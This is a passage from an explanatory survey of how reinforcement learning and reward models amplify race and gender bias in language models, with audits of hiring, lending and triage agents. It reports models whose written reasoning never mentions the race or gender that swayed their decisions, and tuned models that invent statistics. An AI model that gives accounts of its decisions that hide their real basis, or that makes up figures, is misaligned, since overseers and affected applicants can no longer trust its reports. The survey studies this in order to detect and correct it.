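Subtracting 0.24 from all four scores changes no advantage, because the group mean falls by the same amount. The bonus moves a tailored answer into first place only because it differs between answers. A bonus of 0.15 on all four would cancel too. The measured average therefore doesn't drive training by itself. It is a sign that the reward model favors content that suits the group in the prompt, and answers vary in how much of that content they have.

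According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training makes a trait more common, roughly speaking, if the starting model's answers with that trait receive a higher average reward than those without it. In the example, tailored answers average 1.10 before the bonus and general ones 1.30, so training would make tailoring rarer. With the bonus and the constant, the averages are 1.16 and 1.06, so training makes tailoring more common. The same process on the man's prompt favours answers tailored to men, so the answers to the two prompts become more different.

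Dividing by the standard deviation can give a slight preference a large effect. If all four answers are equally good but the tailored ones earn a bonus, their advantage is +1 and the others' is −1, however small the bonus is. A reward model gives slightly different scores to almost any two pieces of text. This may help explain why GRPO amplified bias here but amplified it least in Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, where rewards may have barely differed.

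### Reward gaps in other reward models

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put the cue in the answer instead of the prompt. They trained reward models on advice from Reddit, using upvotes as a record of people's preferences. They then added a sentence such as "I am a woman." to the start of an answer and compared the scores of otherwise identical answers.

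A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice scored answers with "I am a woman" added above the same answers with "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and "I am black" above "I am white" about 79% of the time. The added sentence could also outweigh the quality of the advice. The model normally agreed with Reddit users on 79% of comparisons, but adding "I am a woman." to only the less popular answer cut that agreement by 18 percentage points.

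Demir and colleagues found the opposite, so neither result shows which group reward models favour in general. The two studies differ in the position of the cue and in the training data. Kumar and colleagues also have evidence that the data matter. Before reward training, the underlying language models had varied preferences among the prefixes, but afterwards they favoured "woman" and "black" fairly consistently. On a different dataset with machine-written answers, the reward models generally favoured "white" over "black" and no prefix over either gender prefix.

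To reduce this bias, the researchers added copies of each training comparison with randomly chosen prefixes on the two answers, keeping the original preference. This greatly reduced the prefixes' effect on accuracy and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training with gender prefixes did. The researchers didn't train a language model with the repaired reward models, so the study doesn't show whether the tuned model would treat people more equally.

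A reward model can be biased even when its average reward gap is near zero. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models favoured anti-stereotyped text about race and religion but stereotyped text about gender and professions. These preferences largely cancelled out in the overall score.

Image generation gives a more visible example of optimising against reward model scores. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the random noise from which a generator builds a picture, so that the picture would get a higher score from a reward model. The prompts didn't mention race. With two of the reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the pictures that had first shown black people were labelled by a classifier as showing white people after the adjustment. The generator's weights didn't change, so the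 shift came from optimising for higher scores.

### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tested four additions to GRPO that link the prompts in a pair. Three use rewards, and two of those rely on a fixed rule, τ, that swaps demographic words in an answer. For example, τ changes "she can call her doctor" to "he can call his doctor" but leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged.

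Response matching penalises the model when the two prompts lead to different probabilities for the next token. It also penalises harmless differences in names and pronouns.

Reward symmetrisation scores each answer under its own prompt, scores the swapped version under the other prompt, and averages the two. This lowers the reward of an answer that does well only under its own prompt. But averaging doesn't penalise the gap between the two scores, so an answer with rewards of 10 and 2, which average 6, still ranks above one that earns 5 under both prompts.

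Reward expectation matching brings the average rewards of the two sets of answers together. If μ is the average reward for answers to one prompt and μ′ the average for the other, it minimises

½(μ − μ′)²

GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so the method converts this goal into a correction to each advantage A:

training reward for answer i = Aᵢ − α × (r̄₋ᵢ − r̄′) × (rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and r̄′ is the average reward for the other prompt. Leaving answer i out of the average stops its reward from affecting the gap used to correct it. The gap has the opposite sign for the other prompt. The weight α was 0.1.

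Suppose answers to the man average 2 points more than answers to the woman. An answer to the man that scores 3 points above the others in its group then loses 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6, while an answer to the woman that leads its group by the same margin gains 0.6. The correction therefore closes the gap partly by discouraging the best answers to the better-served person, a form of levelling down. Whether this happened can't be determined from the study's helpfulness score, because the score comes from prompts that mention no demographic group.

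Reward expectation matching also has a problem that comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, which determines the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt but not the overall level of reward for that prompt. The constant lead of 0.24 would therefore look like unequal treatment even if both people received identical answers.

Transformed reward expectation matching fixes this by comparing answers under the same prompt. For the woman's prompt x, it takes the answers written for her, y, and the answers written for the man, y′, reworded by τ to refer to a woman. It does the reverse for the man's prompt, x′, and minimises

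½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Any constant that the reward model adds for a prompt appears on both sides of a subtraction and disappears.

### How the remedies failed in free text

All four remedies scored about the same on helpfulness as plain GRPO, and the judges rated the transformed version highest. Each remedy still produced recognisable failures.

| Training | Typical failure in free-text answers |
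|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | Stereotypes, different advice, changes of tone and invented-looking statistics |
| Response matching | Short demographic phrases inserted into otherwise similar answers |
| Reward symmetrisation | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comment about the person's group |
| Reward expectation matching | Identity or diversity themes for one group, and different advice |
| Transformed version | Mostly unrequested comments or disclaimers |

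With response matching, a question about the job of a "female change management executive" produced a list of duties that included championing gender inclusion, while the list for the male version did not. The two answers began alike and then diverged. Small differences accumulate in long text. If each word has a 1% chance of differing between the two prompts, one-word answers match 99% of the time, but 300-word answers match only about 5%.

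After training with reward symmetrisation, a model gave a man who asked about mortgages a plain comparison of fixed and variable rates, but gave a woman the comparison along with claims that women often prefer fixed rates and face career interruptions. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts, in which case averaging the scores does not discourage it.

The transformed version's lapses were milder. When asked about the schooling of a typical male or female chef, it described ordinary training in both cases and added that the path was open to any gender. The plain GRPO model's answer about the female chef included the claim that women excel in plant-based cuisine.

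Every remedy slowed the growth of bias but none prevented it. Reward expectation matching ended with a DiscrimEval gap far above the starting model's. Even under the transformed version, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than reworded answers written for the other group. In the starting model, the two sets had scored almost the same. Raising α to 0.2 reduced the DiscrimEval gap further but lowered helpfulness and the judges' ratings.

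### Forced choices and judged text

Developers who relied on BBQ alone would have missed the problem. On its ambiguous questions, the model trained with plain GRPO was less biased than the starting model, and it was more accurate on questions that contained the answer. None of the remedies clearly differed from plain GRPO on this test. Forced-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter or word, were similarly misleading about response matching, which did well on them but much worse in free text.

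For the free-text test, three judges rated each answer from 0 to 4 on four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unrequested comments about the group. Demir and colleagues took the median of the judges' scores.

The judges saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine the other, so they could spot a remark about women and career breaks, but not that a woman's otherwise unremarkable answer was shorter than a man's. Their agreement was also modest, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same score 81% of the time on these pairs, but most scores were near the top of the scoring scale, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors, but not a prejudice that all three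 judges share.

The forced-choice and free-text tests also measure fairness towards different people. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes fairness towards the user, who may be writing a CV, from fairness towards people being evaluated, such as applicants whose CVs a system screens. Many of the training prompts resemble the first case, while DiscrimEval tests the second. The DiscrimEval gap grew, which suggests that habits learned from helping users carry over to evaluating other people.

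### When demographic information should matter

The best answer sometimes takes race or gender into account. Demir and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort their 2,582 pairs into three classes according to a policy developed with domain experts.

| Class | Pairs | Example | Desired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | Same content and tone |
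| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Different content |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either approach |

The researchers acknowledge that these labels involve value judgements. When a user asked how to help a black grandmother choose a Medicare plan, plain GRPO recommended being aware of disparities in care for older black people. This counts as a failure under the label "invariant", but some families might find the warning useful. An answer from response matching is easier to object to. It told a black saver that saving regularly makes black people reach their goals 70% faster, a figure that appears to be invented. The DiscrimEval gap doesn't depend on the labels in the same way, because it comes from a separate set of decisions.

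A second experiment mixed all the pairs except the agnostic ones with prompts that mentioned no group, and applied a remedy only to the invariant pairs. The judges' ratings on dependent pairs fell under plain GRPO but stayed close to the starting model's under both remedies. The remedies therefore didn't teach the model to ignore race and gender everywhere. However, the DiscrimEval gap ended up the same with or without a remedy. The transformed version also answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently.

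### How far the result extends

The study covers one small language model, one main reward model and two attributes, each with only two values. The word-swap rule can't change names or subtler signs of a person's group. The researchers chose α for the transformed version partly because it gave the best judge score, which slightly favours that method in the comparison.

The set-up probably made amplification easy to see. The starting model's fine-tuning data contained unusually few demographic cues, while every prompt in the main GRPO run contained one. A commercial model starts with more bias, and fewer of its training prompts contain such cues. The mixed experiment is closer to those conditions, and the DiscrimEval gap grew there too.

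*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found contrary evidence in a much larger set of models. It examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at different points in training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotyping rose most sharply during roughly the first 7% of pretraining. Overall bias scores then stayed fairly stable through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, although some types of bias shifted slightly.

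Both findings may be right. Yahia and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities that models assigned to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and Demir and colleagues also found no increase on BBQ, another test of stereotypes. The rewards differed too. OLMo 2's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. A checker for such answers gives the same mark whoever asks the question, so there is no own-prompt bonus for the model to exploit. It would be useful to test OLMo 2's checkpoints on Demir and colleagues' pairs.

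### Building fairness into the reward model

If the reward model causes part of the problem, one could make it fairer before using it. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, propose FARO, which trains a reward model to predict raters' choices while limiting differences between groups. For its version of demographic parity, let qᵢ be the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer raters preferred, among prompts associated with group i. FARO requires

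|q₁ − qᵢ| ≤ γᵢ

for every other group i, where γᵢ is a tolerance the developer chooses. Training adds a penalty when the reward model breaks this limit, and raises the penalty's weight while the violation continues. Other versions compare groups separately for correct and incorrect predictions, or among people who share a permitted attribute such as age. The guarantee on new data weakens when the smallest group has few comparisons.

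Choi and colleagues also give a limit on how unfair a language model can become during later tuning:

Δ(tuned) ≤ Δ(starting) + √(2 × KL)

Δ is the largest gap between groups, and KL is the divergence of the tuned model from the starting one. By Pinsker's inequality, tuning can change the probability of any event by at most √(KL/2). If one group's rate rises by that amount and another's falls by it, the gap grows by twice that, or √(2 × KL).

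This limit is loose. At a KL of 0.02, it allows the gap to grow by 20 percentage points. Moving from a 50/50 split between two answers to 98/2 gives a KL of 0.60, at which the formula allows the gap to grow by 109 points, more than is possible.

The proof also averages KL over all prompts, which can hide a large change for a small group. Suppose a group accounts for 10% of prompts, and tuning raises its rate of favourable answers from 50% to 98% while leaving other groups' rates unchanged. The average KL is 0.06, so the formula allows the gap to grow by at most 35 points, but the gap has grown by 48. Measuring KL separately for each group would avoid this error.

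Another theorem in the paper states that tuning with a FARO reward model gives a language model at least as fair as tuning with an unconstrained one, apart from a small error term. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the demographic parity constraint equalises how well the reward model predicts raters' preferences for each group, but not which answers it rewards. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the tailored answer for a woman and 80% prefer the general answer for a man. A reward model that predicts both preferences at 80% satisfies the constraint, but a language model tuned with it would still learn to tailor its answers to women and not to men.

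On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the best version of FARO for each model reduced the bias score from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2 2B, from 11.9 to 9.0 for Phi-3 Mini and from 11.4 to 8.0 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Accuracy barely changed for Gemma and Qwen and rose by about 4 points for Phi-3. But these tests compared the original language model with a reward model choosing among the listed answers, so they don't separate the effect of the fairness constraint from that of ordinary reward training, or show what happens when a language model is trained to maximize the reward.

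### Rewarding less biased text

GRPO can also reduce bias if the reward favors less biased text. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained a small reward model to score how biased a sentence is. Three commercial language models supplied the training data by picking the most and least biased sentence in each set of four. The paper then used this reward to train Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on about 21,000 prompts, with four answers per group.

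GRPO is better suited to this than methods that score one answer at a time. Even if all four answers to a provocative prompt are biased, the least biased one gets a positive advantage, so the model still learns from the prompt. The table compares GRPO with PPO and a variant of DPO. The toxicity figures are average scores on each test, and the BBQ column covers only ambiguous questions.

| Phi-2 | Toxicity, BOLD | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | BBQ accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy |
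|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0293 | 0.0282 | 27.5% | 38.4% |
| DPO | 0.0222 | 0.0234 | 28.2% | 39.4% |
| PPO | 0.0268 | 0.0262 | 30.0% | 39.3% |
| GRPO | 0.0140 | 0.0198 | 31.2% | 39.4% |
| GRPO, eight answers per group | 0.0124 | 0.0115 | 37.8% | 41.4% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the stable scores suggest that training didn't damage the model's knowledge. The toxicity results are stronger than the BBQ results. BBQ offers three choices, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. GRPO with four answers per group still scored below that. The reward model was also trained on sentences from BBQ, so BBQ is a less independent test.

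The gain on BBQ didn't carry over to a second model, Llama 3.2 3B. GRPO again reduced toxicity, but BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, a larger drop than under DPO or PPO. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Llama had too few ambiguous questions to learn from, since they made up only 999 of the 21,000 training prompts.

BiasGRPO scores each answer separately, so it can't detect when two polite answers give a man and a woman different advice. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) instead adds a reward for consistent answers to the male and female versions of a question about jobs or investments. It measures consistency by comparing the amount of information in the answers, calculated from entropy. This could catch a woman receiving a less informative answer, but it could miss a difference in the advice itself, such as shares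 for one and bonds for the other, because both answers can contain the same amount of information.

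## Agents that screen applicants, decide loans and triage patients

A language model can discuss race and gender without any sign of prejudice and still treat applicants unequally, because a slight bias can be enough to change a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a hiring agent scores two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and gives one 71 and the other 69. Its written comments on the two would probably be much the same, but if the pass mark is 70, only one applicant gets an interview.

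Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) call this masking in *AgentFairBench*. They didn't find it in their own experiments, but Demir and colleagues saw something similar, with bias falling on BBQ and growing on DiscrimEval.

### Five measures on one matched set

Auditors usually test decisions with matched sets. They write one profile, submit it under several names that suggest different groups, and compare the results. In the invented example below, the agent's pass mark is 70, and the last two columns show outcome counts from the auditor's ten runs of each version.

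| Applicant | Group the name suggests | Score, first run | Advanced, first run | Advanced, ten runs | Asked for more information, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd Becker | White man | 68 | No | 5 | 1 |
| Allison Becker | White woman | 71 | Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Darnell Washington | Black man | 70 | Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Latoya Washington | Black woman | 74 | Yes | 7 | 2 |
| Carlos Hernandez | Hispanic man | 69 | No | 5 | 1 |
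| Maria Hernandez | Hispanic woman | 72 | Yes | 6 | 1 |

- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Four of the other five applicants get a different decision from Todd, so the flip rate against him is 80%.
- The score spread is the highest score minus the lowest, 74 − 68 = 6 points.
- The action-rate difference is the demographic parity gap between the highest and lowest groups, 70% − 50% = 20 percentage points.
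- The difference in requests for information is 20% − 10% = 10 points. An agent that demands more evidence from some groups puts an extra obstacle in their way, even if its final decisions are equal.
- The four-fifths ratio is the lowest selection rate divided by the highest, 50/70 = 0.71. Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination in hiring.

A real audit averages these measures over many profiles. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an annual audit, with such ratios published by sex and by race or ethnicity.

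The flip rate and the score spread don't show which group did worse. An agent that flips at random in both directions can have the same flip rate as one that always flips against women.

The four-fifths rule doesn't account for chance. If the agent in the example advanced all six applicants with the same 60% probability, ten runs of each version would still produce a ratio below 0.80 about 98% of the time.

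### The noise floor and the range correction

Language models often give different answers to the same input. Morla and colleagues sent one request three times to a model set to minimise randomness, and got two different decisions. An audit therefore needs to measure the noise floor, which is how much the output varies when the input stays the same.

Running each profile twice and taking the difference between the two scores gives too low a baseline for judging the spread across six names. The highest and lowest of six scores are usually further apart than two scores are, so this comparison makes a fair agent look biased.

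Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at most x, and Rₖ the range of k scores. A point x on the scale lies between the lowest and highest scores unless all k scores are at or below x or all k are above it. Adding up that probability over the whole scale gives the average range:

E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, which is 2.25 times as large. With σ = 4 points, two runs of the same CV differ by 4.5 points on average, while six runs span 10.1 points. An auditor who treats the six runs as six ethnic and gender groups would report a disparity more than twice the average difference between two runs, even though no disparity exists.

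Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If an agent advances each applicant with a probability of 10%, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time, or 2.6 times as often.

Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft. They found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it as a sign of substantial disparity, but nearly all of it came from comparing six scores with two. To correct for this, they use repeated runs to estimate, separately for each profile, how much six scores would spread from noise alone. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, 32 had a ratio above 1 before the correction and only 10 did after it.

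A second test shuffles the six group labels within each matched set thousands of times. If names make no difference, the result with the real labels should look like the results from the shuffles. Shuffling can't change the highest or lowest score in a set, so this test uses the groups' average scores across all the sets. It can detect a small shift that recurs from profile to profile, even when noise hides it in each one.

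### What AgentFairBench tested

AgentFairBench has 24 invented profiles for hiring, 12 for lending and 12 for medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Each profile appears under six names, as in the example. In hiring, the agent decides whether to advance an applicant and gives a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it decides whether to approve a loan and picks one of five interest-rate tiers. In triage, it decides whether to escalate a patient and rates urgency from 1 to 5.

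The benchmark also varies how much the prompt asks the model to deliberate:

- decide directly
- decide directly, after extra instructions that only add length
- reason step by step first
- play an advocate and a sceptic who reach a consensus
- decide, with the option of stating that it would request more information

Each condition is a single call to one model. The advocate and the sceptic are therefore roles that one model plays, not separate agents that confer, and the model can't request information and receive it. The benchmark also tests models only after training is finished, so it can show whether deliberation widens a disparity but not whether training did.

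Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. They report lending and triage results only for Haiku and Llama. Of the 34 combinations in the main analysis, 23 had a stable noise estimate, and the median ratio of spread to noise among those 23 was 0.88.

The first four rows below are the combinations in which the shuffle test found a consistent ordering of the groups. The last two are those whose spread was clearly above noise. The p-value is the chance of an ordering at least as strong as the one observed if names made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests.

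| Model, task and condition | Average spread | Spread ÷ noise | Four-fifths ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 5.62 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, direct | 2.02 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, advocate and sceptic | 4.21 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, advocate and sceptic | 5.06 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.042 |
| Llama, hiring, step by step | 2.19 | 1.89 | 0.94 | 0.667 |
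| Llama, lending, may request information | 1.08 | 2.40 | 0.86 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, applicants with white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group on the 100-point scale. Averages can differ this much even when the spread in scores is no larger than noise, because averaging reduces noise. If a single score varies by 4 points, an average over 24 profiles and two runs varies by only about 0.6. In the last two rows, the scores spread widely but no group did consistently better or worse, and Llama's unusually repetitive answers make its noise hard to estimate.

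The evidence that names affected hiring scores is stronger than the evidence about which group they hurt. The shuffle test shows only that the names made some difference, and picking out the lowest of six groups after seeing the scores is prone to error. In one result that narrowly missed statistical significance, Haiku scored black men lowest, 4.54 points below the top group. But when Morla and colleagues added 12 new hiring profiles during the study, white men's names scored lowest on those too.

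Only the Sonnet result in the first row failed the four-fifths rule. Sonnet advanced 24 of 48 applicants with white men's names (50.0%) and 31 of 48 with black women's names (64.6%). A difference of seven decisions on invented profiles is weak evidence about a real employer.

Asking the models to deliberate didn't consistently increase the ratio of spread to noise in any task. The ratio rose sharply only for Llama on the lending task (last row). Rates of requesting information didn't differ significantly between groups.

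The null results vary in strength. For lending and triage, Haiku's runs would detect a shift in one group 92% of the time if it were 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, but only 48% of the time if it were 0.5. Haiku also approved 94% of the borderline loan applications, which left little room for names to affect its decisions. A clinician who reviewed the triage task objected that a yes-or-no decision fits it badly, because triage assigns priorities and doesn't turn patients away.

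### Larger audits of hiring

Other audits also find small effects in hiring, often in the same direction. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested models on applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district. They changed details that signal race and gender, such as the applicant's name, and found moderate disparities.

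Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes such experiments with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women and people from racial minorities slightly higher than white men, often by a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers changed the prompt, described the district as mostly white, or left out interview transcripts. The researchers also calculated the ratio behind the four-fifths rule, but it was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Matched applications are more precise because each applicant serves as their own comparison.

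Audits differ on whether white men do worse. Morla and colleagues cite a study by An and colleagues of about 361,000 résumés, in which the direction of bias varied, and one by Haim and colleagues, in which models gave the least favourable advice about people with names associated with black women. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites Wilson and Caliskan's finding that language models used to retrieve résumés reproduce many of the race and gender disparities of earlier hiring algorithms.

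An audit that compares models with human employers should give both the same task. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) follows the design of a large field experiment on US employers as closely as possible. It uses 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented applicants who differ only in their names.

### Triage and contact centres

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) found bias against women in two of five models. They took records from a Boston emergency department, added invented names, and made a second version of each record with the opposite gender and a new name. The models assigned an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent) to both versions in each of the 9,346 pairs.

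The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did. The last two columns give the flip rates under two remedies: removing the patient's name, age and gender, and telling the model to ignore demographics.

| Model | Flip rate | Women to men rated less urgent | Flip rate, details removed | Flip rate, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
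| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 34.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 48.9% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models react to gender more than chance would explain, because every flip rate exceeds the 5% threshold they set in advance. The fourth column gives reason to doubt this for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. With the name, age and gender removed, the two versions of a patient should be identical, so any remaining flips are probably noise. These three models still flipped about as often as, or more often than, when the versions differed in gender. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeated cases.

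DeepSeek's bias is still real, because noise should affect men and women equally. Its ratio of 2.15 means the woman got the less urgent level in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%, a difference that flip rates alone don't show. With the personal details removed, the ratio fell to 1.00. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

A calibration check would also miss it. At each urgency level DeepSeek assigned, the hospital's admission rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

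The test does not measure harm. A flip shows that the model gave two versions of a patient different triage levels, but not which level was right. The test also omits how the patient looks and breathes, which a triage nurse would see.

Agents can also judge people who already have a job, such as contact-centre workers, whose pay and promotion can depend on how their calls are graded. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models as graders on 3,000 real transcripts, changing details that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the worker's name, a religious phrase or the politeness of the wording. The flip rate, the share of judgments that reversed after such a change, ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Larger models with more safety training were less unfair, but more accurate models weren't necessarily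 fairer.

Telling the model about the worker's past performance caused the largest changes, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. Past performance isn't a protected attribute, but if an earlier review was biased, relying on it would carry the bias into the next one, as a recruiting agent's memory can.

### Why the direction differs between studies

One explanation for the higher ratings for women and minorities is that developers overcorrected when they trained models against the best-known kinds of discrimination. Knowledge at Wharton reports that researchers see overcorrection during later training as a possible cause, which would fit the hiring results from several companies' models. But these audits test finished models, so overcorrection remains a guess until someone runs the same matched applications through a model before and after that training.

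Bias also depends on the task. Research has found that doctors tend to underestimate the urgency of women's heart problems, and models may have learned this from medical text. However, Gemini's bias only partly matched human bias. Among heart attack patients, younger women have the largest known disadvantage compared with men of the same age, but Gemini's bias was strongest against women over 65 and absent for those under 45. Young and Matthews suggest that models may be quicker to assume a harmless cause when an older woman has acute symptoms.

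Studies also differ in the kind of system they test. Some test résumé search, which ranks documents by how well they match a job description and may not include a step where the model assesses whether a decision is fair. Others test chatbots that advise a user about someone else.

Models respond to different cues. When Young and Matthews changed only the stated gender, not the name, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.57, but Gemini's was 1.00. An audit that signals gender in only one way could therefore find bias in one model and miss it in another.

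### What names signal besides race

A name can suggest class, age, religion and country of birth as well as race and gender. Morla and colleagues asked ten people and four language models which race each of their 30 names suggested, and all of them got every name right. But the social class that the names suggested tended to follow race, so the experiment can't separate the two.

Two of the models also classified whether each name belonged to someone born abroad. One labelled Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70% of its ratings and the other in 100%, compared with at most 10% for black and white names. A lower score for Carlos Hernandez could therefore reflect his assumed immigration status. The white men's lower scores might partly reflect pronunciation, since people found their names harder to pronounce than those of four of the other five groups. Three of the four significant results kept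 the same direction after the names that shared the hardest surname were removed.

With only five names per group, the effect of a single name can look like an effect of the group. Dropping one name, Allison Schroeder, changed Haiku's average spread in one hiring condition by 3.29 points, more than any of the significant differences between groups.

A name-based audit measures the effect of everything a name suggests, including race and class, so an employer cannot tell from the audit alone which of them the model reacted to. The disparity is unacceptable either way, because applicants still lose interviews over their names.

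### Anti-bias instructions that stopped working

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023 that such instructions worked well on their short hypothetical decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated this kind of test with newer models and then made the hiring task more realistic.

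The researchers used four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In the simple setting, these kept the gap in interview rates between black and white applicants at 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then kept the same instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to between 6 and 9 points.

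Every gap favoured black applicants over white ones, and women over men. The bias was about the same size without the phrases in Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. (For this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.) A strict standard probably puts more applicants close to the cut-off, where a small preference can change the decision.

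The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer checking that reasoning for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

Later audits also give reasons to doubt that instructions work reliably. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that instructions improved consistency only modestly. In Young and Matthews' triage test, an instruction to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but barely changed DeepSeek's. It also roughly tripled or quadrupled flip rates for Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano. Much of that increase may be noise, but added noise is also a problem in a triage agent. Step-by-step reasoning did worse, raising DeepSeek's flip rate to 57.5% and leading Gemini to put 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

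### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks instead try to stop the model from using race and gender internally. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for inputs about white people and, separately, for otherwise similar inputs about black people. They rescaled the difference between the two averages to get a direction u that tracks race, and found a direction for gender in the same way.

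The edit then moves every activation v to a neutral point along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If white applicants average 3 and black applicants −1, then b = 1, and the edit gives every applicant a value of 1 while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers apply the edit at every layer and every word while the model runs, so the model needs no retraining.

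They found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' short hypothetical decisions, but the edit also worked on real résumés with company details. It reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. In some résumés without names, the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically black college or a mostly white one. The race-based edit reduced the gap there too, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race, rather than only to the colleges' prestige.

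The edit had little effect on general ability in most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the models' acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models. It removed only about half the bias and didn't generalize well to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks's own tests cover only two races and two genders, and mostly leave out the detailed job descriptions a real recruiter would include. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model can't apply it without the developer's help.

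Removing personal details suits hiring better than medicine, where a patient's sex and age can matter to the decision. When Young and Matthews removed names, ages and genders from the triage records, DeepSeek's bias against women disappeared, but its agreement with the hospital's triage levels fell from 0.54 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

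## Groups of agents that pass decisions to one another

A lender might have one language model summarise an application, a second assess the risk and a third make the decision. Developers build such workflows because several agents often do a task better than one. Nobody retrains a model in the studies below, so any amplification comes from how the agents exchange answers. The baseline is one agent working alone. Unlike the advocate and the sceptic in AgentFairBench, each agent here is a separate call to a model and reads what other agents wrote.

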